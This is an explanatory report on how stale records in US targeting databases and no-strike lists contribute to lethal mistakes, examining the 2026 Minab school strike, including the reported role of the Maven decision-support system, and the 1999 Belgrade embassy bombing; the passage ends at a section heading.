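# How errors in non-combat military data systems lead to lethal mistakes

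## From a record in a database to a target

A *non-combat data system* is a military system that stores, moves or sorts information and does not itself aim or release a weapon. Armed forces run many of them. Analysts keep databases of foreign bases, bridges and power stations. Supply clerks track parts and ammunition, and maintenance crews log the state of each vehicle. Other systems hold lists of hospitals and embassies that nobody may attack, identity files that link a name to a phone or a face, and the routes and times that aid groups send to a military before a convoy leaves. A newer kind holds labelled examples, such as pictures that people have marked "tank" or "not a tank" to train recognition software.

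Errors in these systems can still kill, because the people who aim weapons rely on the data. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts how, in February 2026, a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed as part of a naval base. The normal process for choosing a target shows how an outdated entry can lead to a strike.

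The US process for turning a database record into a target is unusually well documented, thanks to two instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the most senior US officers: *Target Development Standards* (2016) and *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Both are about a decade old, so details such as deadlines may have changed.

### One building, step by step

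Suppose a foreign army stores truck parts in a brick warehouse on the edge of a provincial town. A US analyst spots the warehouse on satellite images and creates a facility record, the database entry that gives a site's location, function and status. For decades such entries have gone into the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the DIA manages. The warehouse gets an identification number, coordinates, an outline and a five-digit category code for what goes on inside. Hospitals, mosques and civilian schools each have their own code, and several later steps sort buildings by code.

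Few of the people who can read the record can change it. Each kind of facility has a "responsible producer", an organisation whose analysts have permission to create, update or delete entries in the controlled part of the database. An officer elsewhere who notices that the warehouse has closed can only request a change. Updating records is also slow. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that MIDB relied heavily on manual updates and lacked the capacity to store everything that forces needed. Katherine Bukolt, who ran the programme to replace MIDB, compared it to a spreadsheet in remarks published by AFCEA, a military communications association. The DIA began developing the replacement, known as MARS, in 2018 to automate much of this work. Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) reported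 a delay of about a year, and Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later gave early 2026 as the date for full operation, after which the DIA would retire MIDB.

Now suppose the army moves out and a charity opens a clinic in the warehouse. The entry was once correct, but nobody has updated it, so it is a stale record. The change triggers no alert, so someone has to notice the clinic and tell the responsible producer.

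Meanwhile, a war plan calls for cutting the army's supplies. Any military service, agency or combatant command (one of the large US headquarters, such as Central Command for the Middle East) can propose the warehouse as a target. Staff called targeteers start with the existing record and build an electronic folder around it. If the record looks old or incomplete, they should ask the intelligence agencies for fresh material. Someone who didn't build the folder then checks that it is complete, and the warehouse becomes a candidate target.

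The next step is *target vetting*, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The command sends the folder to at least four agencies: the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery and maps). They normally have 10 working days to review a batch of about 20 targets. They look at nine elements, including the building's location, function and importance to the enemy, and the sources for this information. Each agency can then agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain.

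Each agency votes only on whether the intelligence it produces confirms that the building performs the function listed in the database. An agency that has produced no intelligence on the warehouse should abstain and give that as the reason. The DIA votes on entries in a database that it also manages. Nobody may correct the folder during the session. A commander may skip vetting, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff standards warn that doing so can significantly raise the risk of the operation.

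*Target validation* is a separate check that a proposed target is lawful and fits the commander's orders. A military lawyer makes a recommendation and a senior officer decides. They consult the folder, the law of war, the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when force is allowed) and the war plan. They do this when the warehouse goes onto a planning list and again before it goes onto a list for attack. They usually don't investigate the building afresh, so if the folder wrongly describes a clinic as an army parts store, the clinic can be approved as a legitimate target.

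The *no-strike list* might catch the problem. It lists protected sites, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, that may not be attacked without special authority. The combatant command for the region owns the list, its commander approves it, and a coordinator keeps it up to date. The list can also include sites that forces spare for policy reasons, such as to avoid damaging relations with allies. NATO (2016) doctrine also refers to such a list and calls for particular care when planners consider targets near listed sites.

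Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff no-strike instruction, staff can start the no-strike list by searching MIDB for the protected category codes, and the results become the foundation of the list. This search would miss a clinic that still carries the code for a depot. Officers also compare the target lists with the no-strike list whenever one of them changes, and check each target against the latest version before an attack. These checks would find no conflict over the clinic, because both lists draw on the same wrong code.

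A site can also get onto the list regardless of its code. Diplomats, allies, aid workers and other government agencies can report where protected sites are, and a command may add a site before anyone has verified it. So a message from the charity could save the clinic if it reached the right office and someone there connected it with the warehouse.

Only a certified analyst may now measure the aimpoint, the exact spot the weapon should hit. The analyst uses high-grade imagery to record its latitude, longitude and elevation, along with the margin of error, and a second person reviews the result. If anyone later finds a mistake in the coordinates, the rule is to delete the point and create a new one under a new identifier. These are probably the most carefully controlled data in the chain, but they cover only the building's location and add no information about who is inside.

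Planners then choose a weapon and estimate collateral damage, the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian property. They consult tables of weapon effects and population density, and check the no-strike list again for protected sites nearby. The imagery for this step should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver. According to a footnote, however, this rule sets no standard for refreshing the database, and the analyst at this stage is mostly studying the target's surroundings. The 2015 revision reworded one of the method's basic questions to reflect that confirming the target's identity is not primarily that analyst's responsibility. The analyst might well notice an ambulance in the clinic's yard, but the procedure doesn't rely on it.

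After the commander approves a ranked list of targets, a crew receives orders that specify the coordinates and the weapon. A pilot may see the building, but sailors who launch a cruise missile from far out at sea will not. Analysts then assess the damage, again from imagery and other intelligence, and update the target folder. If they still think the building was a parts store, they will count a collapsed roof as a success until someone reports that there were patients inside.

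Months or years can pass between the first listing and the strike, and the rules account for this delay. Staff should keep monitoring approved targets, and each command sets a maximum age for the intelligence behind them. A target whose intelligence exceeds that age comes off the list until the agencies have vetted it again. Before then, the agencies vet it again only if someone has observed a significant change in its function. The age limit is the stronger of the two safeguards because it applies even if no one has noticed that a building has become a clinic. How much it protects depends on the limit the command sets and on whether "updating" the file involves a new look at the building.

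### When there are only minutes

Everything described so far belongs to deliberate targeting, where planners know the target in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up unexpectedly or too late for the planned list. A typical example is a truck-mounted rocket launcher that has just fired and is about to drive away. The joint targeting doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) gives these attacks their own sequence of steps, which begins with finding the target.

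Most of the slow checks are skipped or shortened. Even expedited vetting allows the agencies up to 48 hours, but the launcher will be gone in ten minutes. Staff must still check the target against the no-strike list and make a quick collateral damage estimate. Otherwise, they depend on live video, radio reports and whatever their screens show about the area.

Attacks on protected sites can also require less paperwork. Normally a command must take a hospital or school off the no-strike list before anyone may attack it. That requirement lapses if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the site and the strike can't wait, or if troops are under fire from it. The exception is reasonable because soldiers under fire can't wait for a database update, but it makes the decision depend on what a few people believe at that moment.

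The two kinds of attack are therefore open to different errors. Staff preparing a planned attack have time to find a stale record but may not check for one. When the target is fleeting, an accurate record may exist but never reach the crew.

### Is an intelligence database really "non-combat"?

Calling a parts catalogue "non-combat" causes little argument. Identity records are less clear, since the same file can be used to pay a soldier or to hunt for a suspect. Aid routes and training labels fall somewhere in between. Most of the dispute is about intelligence databases.

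These data systems can be called non-combat partly because of who keeps and uses them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff standards describe the intelligence agencies as organisations that "do not explicitly support targeting", although their analysis may support it case by case. Diplomats, defence planners and people who buy equipment also use the same records, and most of them will never propose a target.

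GAO found that MIDB connects to hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations tools. Defence officials told the auditors that keeping it running was crucial, particularly because it supplies intelligence for targeting. MIDB also holds the target lists, the agencies' votes and many of the aimpoints, so it seems to be part of targeting in any ordinary sense of the word.

The second argument seems to better describe how militaries use the database. But the database still doesn't aim or fire, which matters legally because states' legal reviews of new weapons depend on what counts as a weapon. "Non-combat" is best read as a description of what the system does, not of how far it is from the killing.

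### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Increasingly, another layer of software sits between the database and the commander. This software, called a *decision-support system*, sorts information or recommends actions to a person who decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace the idea to the 1970s, when such programs ran on elaborate decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data.

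Wood and colleagues explain the software's role using a well-known military model of decision-making, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software mainly helps with observing and orienting, by turning raw intelligence into a picture of the situation. It can also help with deciding, by generating options and ranking them. One example they give is MetaConstellation, made by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, ships' tracking signals and social media posts, and uses image-recognition models to pick out vehicles and structures. According to Palantir, it can also alert users when conditions they have set are met, and it takes questions in plain English.

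An autonomous weapon covers the fourth stage as well. Once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A decision-support system might put the warehouse at the top of a list of supply sites, but a person would still have to approve the strike.

That is a real difference, and Wood and colleagues are right that an objection to one kind of system may not apply to the other. They group intelligence processing and target recommendation under decision support, and treat weapons, logistics and administrative software separately. But the human decision is only as good as the information the person can check. A program that reads an outdated record will rank the clinic exactly as it would rank a working depot, and an officer with a minute to spare and no other source has little basis for questioning the ranking.

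### What the law asks of an attacker

The basic duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, but Just Security notes that states widely recognise the rules at issue here as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined the treaty.

An attacker may aim only at *military objectives*. A building qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because the test depends on current circumstances, an old record that a warehouse held truck parts does not make it a military objective if it holds patients today. A school can also lose its protection if soldiers store weapons there. If it is unclear whether a place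 that normally serves civilians still does, the attacker must presume that it does.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible with the time and information available, so a planner with three months must do more to verify a target than a pilot with three minutes. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake excuses an attacker, but a planner who had months and never looked at a recent photograph has a weak case under almost any interpretation of the law.

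The last duty, which applies until the end of the attack, is to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If a pilot on the final approach to the warehouse sees a red cross on the roof and parents queuing with children at the door, the pilot must break off, regardless of what the folder contains or how many people have approved it.

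## Minab, 2026: a school listed as a naval building

The strike on Minab closely resembles the warehouse example, with a school in place of the clinic and a naval base in place of the depot. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was in Minab, a town in southern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. It was on land that had been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces with its own navy. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the school while children were waiting for their parents to collect them.

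Satellite images, videos and survivors' accounts give a fairly good picture of the building and the attack. The American side is much harder to check because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Almost everything known about the database, the reviews and the role of AI comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters, and the officials' accounts don't always agree.

### How the building became a school

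In 2013 the building was part of the base. Google Earth images from that year show no wall between it and the rest of the base, but one had gone up by 2016, according to a PBS report on WHYY. The fact-checking site PolitiFact gives the same dates. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

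The New York Times (2026) found other changes in the images. Watchtowers near the building had disappeared, and three entrances now opened to the public. The asphalt had a painted sports field, and the walls were now blue and pink. It isn't clear exactly when the school opened, but a play area appears on Google Earth by 2017. By 2018 a commercial satellite image showed a football pitch, playground markings and lines for pupils to stand in at assembly. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation that reported that last detail. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, so its headlines need more caution than the findings it passes on.

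The primary school remained close to the military, physically and socially, but that did not make it a military objective. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) places it inside the same outer wall as the Guard base. It was one of more than 30 schools of that name, set up for families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were officers' children, and others came from the town, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

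Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in public Iranian business listings, and that an ordinary internet search might have been enough to prevent the strike.

### The note of 2019

At least one American analyst spotted the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached it.

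An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account. The official said that one analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs to reach the people who developed targets.

An analyst outside the organisation responsible for a record can only ask for a change. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command was probably responsible for this one. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the analyst ever sent either of them a request. If so, somebody received a correction and didn't act on it, and if not, the analyst may have assumed that writing the note was enough.

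According to The Decoder, reviewers examined the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. A letter from Senator Kaine's office to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Kaine was relying on press reports, so the letter adds no independent evidence, but it describes the problem well, because each review renewed the approval without correcting the record.

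Old imagery may not fully explain the mistake, although it is the usual explanation. The imagery was seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder. By 2019, seven years before the strike, the wall, the entrances and the playground were all there. If the figure is right, the reviewers had, or could have had, a picture of a school and still passed the site as military. They may have checked only that the building was standing, or they may have been looking at the whole compound, where the painted playground takes up a small corner. A newer image would not necessarily have helped a reviewer who wasn't asking what the building was for.

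Lack of attention probably contributed too. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that specialists generally designate a building as a possible target years in advance, under several layers of oversight, and may not look at it again until someone considers a strike.

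It's still uncertain what the record called the building. One person told the Washington Post that it appeared as a factory and was an approved target. A second mentioned an arms depot in the same area and didn't know whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. The people who briefed The New York Times said only that the DIA's "target coding" marked the building as military. The factory and the naval facility could be the same entry, since bases have workshops, but either way the building was not coded as a school.

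### An old database and a late replacement

There were signs of trouble with American target data before Minab. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and GAO pointed out its limits in 2020. The *Los Angeles Times*, as The Decoder recounts, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The newspaper also reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or even 20 years old.

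MARS, the automated replacement, was due to be fully operational at almost exactly the time of the strike. After the strike, The Decoder still described the transition as years behind schedule, so it is unclear how much of the old system MARS had replaced by the end of February, or has replaced since.

MARS might not have saved the school. Automation should make it easier to add new material to a record, but only if the place where an analyst writes a note is connected to the database. Someone also has to decide what happens when a note contradicts an existing entry. If the system keeps both but displays the old one, the people building a target folder will still see the old information. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, the DIA did not address them, and a spokesperson referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

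### From the list to the launch order

War with Iran was one of the contingencies the United States had been planning for the longest. Albergotti describes a target list that officials compiled over decades, with Central Command maintaining it and military lawyers reviewing it. The compound in Minab would have been a deliberate target, chosen long in advance. But the Washington Post found that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and it isn't known whether the school was one of them. A former senior defence official told the paper it would be surprising if the site hadn't already been on a list.

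Officers at Central Command then used the DIA's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The New York Times reported this from people who knew the preliminary findings, and two sources gave the same account in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The coordinates seem to have been accurate, since a precision strike severely damaged the building, and the error was in the description of the building at those coordinates.

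Those officers had a duty to check what the DIA gave them. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers should use imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to confirm and update the target. The New York Times reports that these checks sometimes don't happen in fast-moving situations, such as the first days of a war. Time pressure is a weaker explanation here than it seems, because the United States started this war and had some control over its date. The target was also a building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade, so the strike could have waited another day for somebody to look at a photograph.

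The time pressure came from the size of the opening attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, the US military's data-fusion and targeting platform. The total reached 13,000 after a month. The agencies usually vet targets in batches of about 20, with 10 working days for each batch, so 1,000 targets would make about 50 batches. Batches can overlap, and the agencies may have vetted many of these targets years before, but rechecking them all just before the war would have been a huge job.

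One of the main open questions is whether anyone repeated the vetting. Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, according to *The Decoder*, but it remains unclear whether it asked for target vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Three people who know the process told the *Washington Post* that older targets may not have been vetted again. These accounts don't really conflict, because the official was describing what a competent command would do, while the other three were guessing what this one did.

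Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, includes a more serious allegation, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*, summarises an earlier CNN report in which three sources described messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats the same CNN story, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

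If those sources are right, a safeguard worked by warning that the target data was too old, and people with authority overrode it. This is a different failure from a missing link between two databases, which can go unnoticed. The reported warnings did not mention a school, so the commanders may not have known that they were about to attack children, but they would have been aware that they didn't know what was in some of the buildings.

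Civilian harm teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and contribute to no-strike lists (Michigan Public, 2026). Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one as part of much wider cuts under Hegseth, according to the Bloomberg investigation that Erfan summarises. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The other nine might have caught the error, because they would have looked for civilians in the compound. But the no-strike list they would have checked was already out of date before the cuts, and people at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence knew it, according to Wes Bryant, who joined the centre in 2024 and spoke to the Associated Press. The cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the list. Like the clinic in the warehouse, a school with a military code could be missing even from a list updated that week.

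### The morning of 28 February

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, the teachers decided to send the children home. They rang parents on landlines, two people told the Associated Press. At 10:15 state media announced the closure of schools across the country. One father heard the explosions ten minutes after he fetched his ten-year-old son. He had also offered a lift to two young relatives, but they said their own father was on his way.

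Accounts of when the strike happened differ by more than half an hour. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, and Just Security gives a range of 10:00 to 10:45. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian casualties, quotes a teacher who was in the yard with preschoolers when the first missile hit at about 11:16. An Iranian news site gave 11:20. Abdollah Karyanipak, who was waiting at the front door for his two sons, told the Washington Post he arrived at about 11:20. The first reports on social media appeared shortly after 11:30. The witness accounts and the social media reports fit the later time better.

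The number of missiles is uncertain as well. Airwars records at least two on the school and the pharmacy next to it, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three. The counts may differ partly because they cover different areas, since the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. After the first explosion, staff moved a group of pupils into the school's prayer room for protection. A Red Crescent doctor said the next missile struck that part of the building, and only a few of the children there survived. The blast threw Karyanipak backwards, and both of his sons died.

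The missiles were almost certainly American. A video verified by The New York Times shows a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships, hitting the base beside the school on the same day. The Washington Post had eight munitions experts review footage of a strike near the school, and they also identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Just Security reports that fragments in photographs from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk. Neither Iran nor Israel has the weapon. President Trump suggested that Iran might have used Tomahawks but offered no evidence.

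This is also why the duty to break off an attack had little chance of working. Parents were at the door and children were in the yard, but nobody in the chain of command could see them.

### How many people died

The most careful counts of the dead range from 156 to 168. Airwars found the names of 157 people killed, including 123 children, none older than 13. It estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured, the Associated Press reported. In April the prosecutor of Minab County, Ebrahim Taheri, lowered the official Iranian figure from 168 to 156. That total comprises 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

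Earlier figures were often higher. Iranian officials and state media put the toll at 175 or more, according to The New York Times and the Washington Post. State media also reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers had died, or 182 people, according to CNN. Iran's ambassador said 150 students had died, Ali and Stewart (2026) reported for Reuters. The news agency AFP could not reach the site and was unable to verify any toll, according to its *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026).

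The later, lower counts deserve more trust. They are based on names and, in some cases, on DNA tests, because the explosions had left many bodies unrecognizable. The Iranian state had also made 168 a symbol, and its footballers wore the number on pins at the World Cup, so a local prosecutor had no obvious reason to lower it unless it was wrong.

### What part did Maven play?

Maven, Palantir's decision-support system, combines intelligence, surveillance and logistics data on one screen, where commanders can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Anthropic's language model Claude worked inside it, quickly scanning and summarising documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. During the planning, Maven suggested targets, ranked them and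 supplied coordinates, according to the Washington Post. There is little doubt, then, that the US military used AI to prepare the campaign, but it is disputed whether AI had anything to do with this school.

Few people have spoken about it under their own names. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that the military was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He was talking about the campaign in general, and Central Command declined to comment on the school. According to Erfan, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

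The anonymous sources from March mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-crunching software caused the mistake, and thought it unlikely. They regarded the mistake as the sort of human error that is common in war. The newspaper added that Claude does not create targets directly but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Albergotti, whose sources included former military officials, goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Analysts had missed small changes in satellite images and publicly available information, which a computer can search quickly.

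By September, officials involved in the internal review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was among the causes, along with old intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it didn't. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes well beyond this reporting, because the officials were unnamed and listed AI as one of several causes, and the Pentagon has officially said only that the matter is under investigation.

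The March and September accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. No public evidence shows that Maven picked out the school by itself, and the building was probably on a list before the software existed in its present form. People created the bad record and failed to correct it. But if officers then spent less time on each target because they believed the software was checking the underlying intelligence, the software still affected the outcome, even without malfunctioning. Former officials told O'Connor that across the war as a whole, the AI systems largely worked as programmed and the humans may have been unable to keep up.

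Palantir's defence is correct but incomplete. The company did not write the entry for Minab, and a program given a wrong code will normally pass it on. But the staff apparently believed that Maven checked for contradictions, either because somebody had told them so or because they assumed it from a screen that looked authoritative and brought everything together. Palantir has since added such checks to Maven, which shows that they were possible, but not that the company had ever promised them.

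According to Albergotti, the military had computer vision software that could compare old and new satellite images for changes. Human reviewers commonly look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send a target to that software if they notice an anomaly. Under this practice, using the tool best suited to finding the change depended on a person first noticing something wrong. A reviewer who believed that the compound was a naval base, and had no older image to compare, would have had little reason to notice anything. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab.

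Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, told the *Washington Post* that supplying a model with current and accurate data was "your biggest challenge", and told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a profession that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said it was hard to find people to do the job even in 2017. If he is right, the US military bought a much faster way of processing targets when it was short of people who knew how to check them.

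Responsibility for the data and the software was also divided among four organizations, each of which can blame another with some justification. The DIA supplied the record, Central Command based the strike on it, and Palantir made the software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was responsible for the imagery and, at the time, for Maven itself.

### An unpublished investigation

The military normally studies its own strikes in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. According to Cohen, analysts finished both within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had struck the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Commanders had not ordered this stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

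Those sources suspected a political motive. A third-stage review in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the head of the DIA lost the job afterwards. A US official instead told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed someone from outside both Central Command and the agencies that had taken part. That is a reasonable argument for an independent inquiry but a weaker one for leaving out the DIA's analysis, which one of the sources said could have continued at the same time and served as evidence.

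Cohen's sources said Central Command restricted the interviews with those involved in the strike to a handful of officers while other commanders were still attacking targets in Iran. If other records in the same database had the same kind of error, the people using them could not learn from what had gone wrong at Minab.

Members of Congress have said that an American general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not publicly named, submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The official who spoke to Cohen blamed the delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which matches what reporters have found about the 2019 note and the later reviews.

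Lawmakers tried to force the Pentagon to release its report. A defence bill in June proposed to withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until they received an unredacted copy, according to WOKV's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand. Most of the pressure came from Democrats, but Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information.

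The administration's statements changed over time. Trump first blamed Iran, then promised to accept the result of the inquiry. In June he said of the strike, "I don't think it was us", and admitted he had not read the report. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might "possibly" be the explanation, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Airwars notes that as of June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the Guard base. By contrast, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

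In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also carried the story. As of early December, the report still appears to be unpublished.

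## Belgrade, 1999: an embassy recorded at its old address

In Minab, the coordinates were right but the description of the target was wrong. In Belgrade, 27 years earlier, American planners correctly described their target as a Yugoslav military supply agency but mistook the Chinese embassy for the agency's building. The no-strike list included the embassy, but at an address it had left in 1996.

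Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 staff. Within eleven weeks, the US government had publicly explained the mistake in far more detail than it has yet given about Minab.

The first full account is *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, the text of a presentation that Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave in Beijing on 17 June. On 22 July, the director of the CIA, George Tenet (1999), described the same events to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. The two accounts agree on nearly everything, often word for word, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

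### From a street address to an aim point

CIA officers began considering the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement as a target in March. The CIA did not normally put together target files on its own and had no written procedure for doing so. Zakaria (1999) reported for Reuters that Tenet told Congress this was the only target the agency nominated during the war. A New York Times investigation, summarised in FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, traced the idea to a small CIA office that tracked the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An analyst there downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The form made the proposal look more advanced than it was.

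The CIA had a street address for the directorate, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade. The Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) describes the address as probably correct. But a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, and none of the three maps the CIA consulted showed the directorate. The main one, an American government map from 1997, had no street numbers.

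An intelligence officer therefore estimated where number 2 should be. On the 1997 map, the officer marked three buildings with known addresses: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All three were about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer then drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers there matched those at the other end of the lines.

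Tenet called the techniques "intersection" and "resection", which soldiers learn for finding distant points on a map. A soldier takes compass bearings on landmarks and uses geometry to work out the position. In Belgrade, the position depended on the city's house numbering. According to the State Department, the method works only if parallel streets are numbered the same way, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and if the numbering continues when a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were wrong.

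A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Two streets run north from the same avenue. On the eastern street, number 2 is 100 metres from the avenue. An analyst looking for number 2 on the western street draws a line straight across and marks the building 100 metres up. But the first 300 metres of the western street have a different name, and the numbering starts after them, so the real number 2 is 100 metres further on, 400 metres from the avenue. If there is a building every 60 metres, the analyst has marked one five buildings away from the right one.

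A bomb that lands within ten metres of its coordinates will then reliably hit the wrong building. A single confirmed address on the western street would have exposed the mistake. More landmarks on the eastern street would not have, because they would be consistent with one another but provide no information about the western street. The method also gives no margin of error, so on a form its result looks as exact as a surveyed position.

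Sources disagree on the size of the real error, but every figure is large enough to reach a different building. Tenet put it at about 300 metres, Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* gives 440 metres, and the New York Times reported 1,000 yards.

### Nobody asked how the CIA had found the building

The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings, but no one at any of them explained or questioned the method. The file sent to the military carried no warning that the location was an estimate. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre (1999), testified that senior officers normally assume a target is in the right place and discuss whether it is worth attacking. Hamre believed they would have objected if the file had described the method. That seems likely, since even an official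 at the May briefing called the extrapolation "less than precise".

Regional specialists had little part in the decision. The CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999) records that analysts on the agency's Balkan task force followed an electronic discussion of the target but did not join it. The memo adds that they had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake.

The reviewers did not catch the error in satellite images either. They saw no flags or seals, and although the building had a fence, so did many Yugoslav targets. Officials at the May briefing thought it could pass for an administrative headquarters. A senior intelligence official disagreed, telling the New York Times that any imagery expert should have seen that it looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government building.

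The reference to a warehouse is odd because the target was supposed to be an office. The description seems to have changed as the file was passed on. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a former intelligence officer from the Kosovo war, writing as dolos (2026), recalls that that night's attack plan listed the target as "Belgrade Warehouse 1". France's chief of defence staff told the New York Times that he had not objected because he had heard it was an arms store. Those who approved the attack may not all have pictured the same kind of building.

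### Why the no-strike check gave no warning

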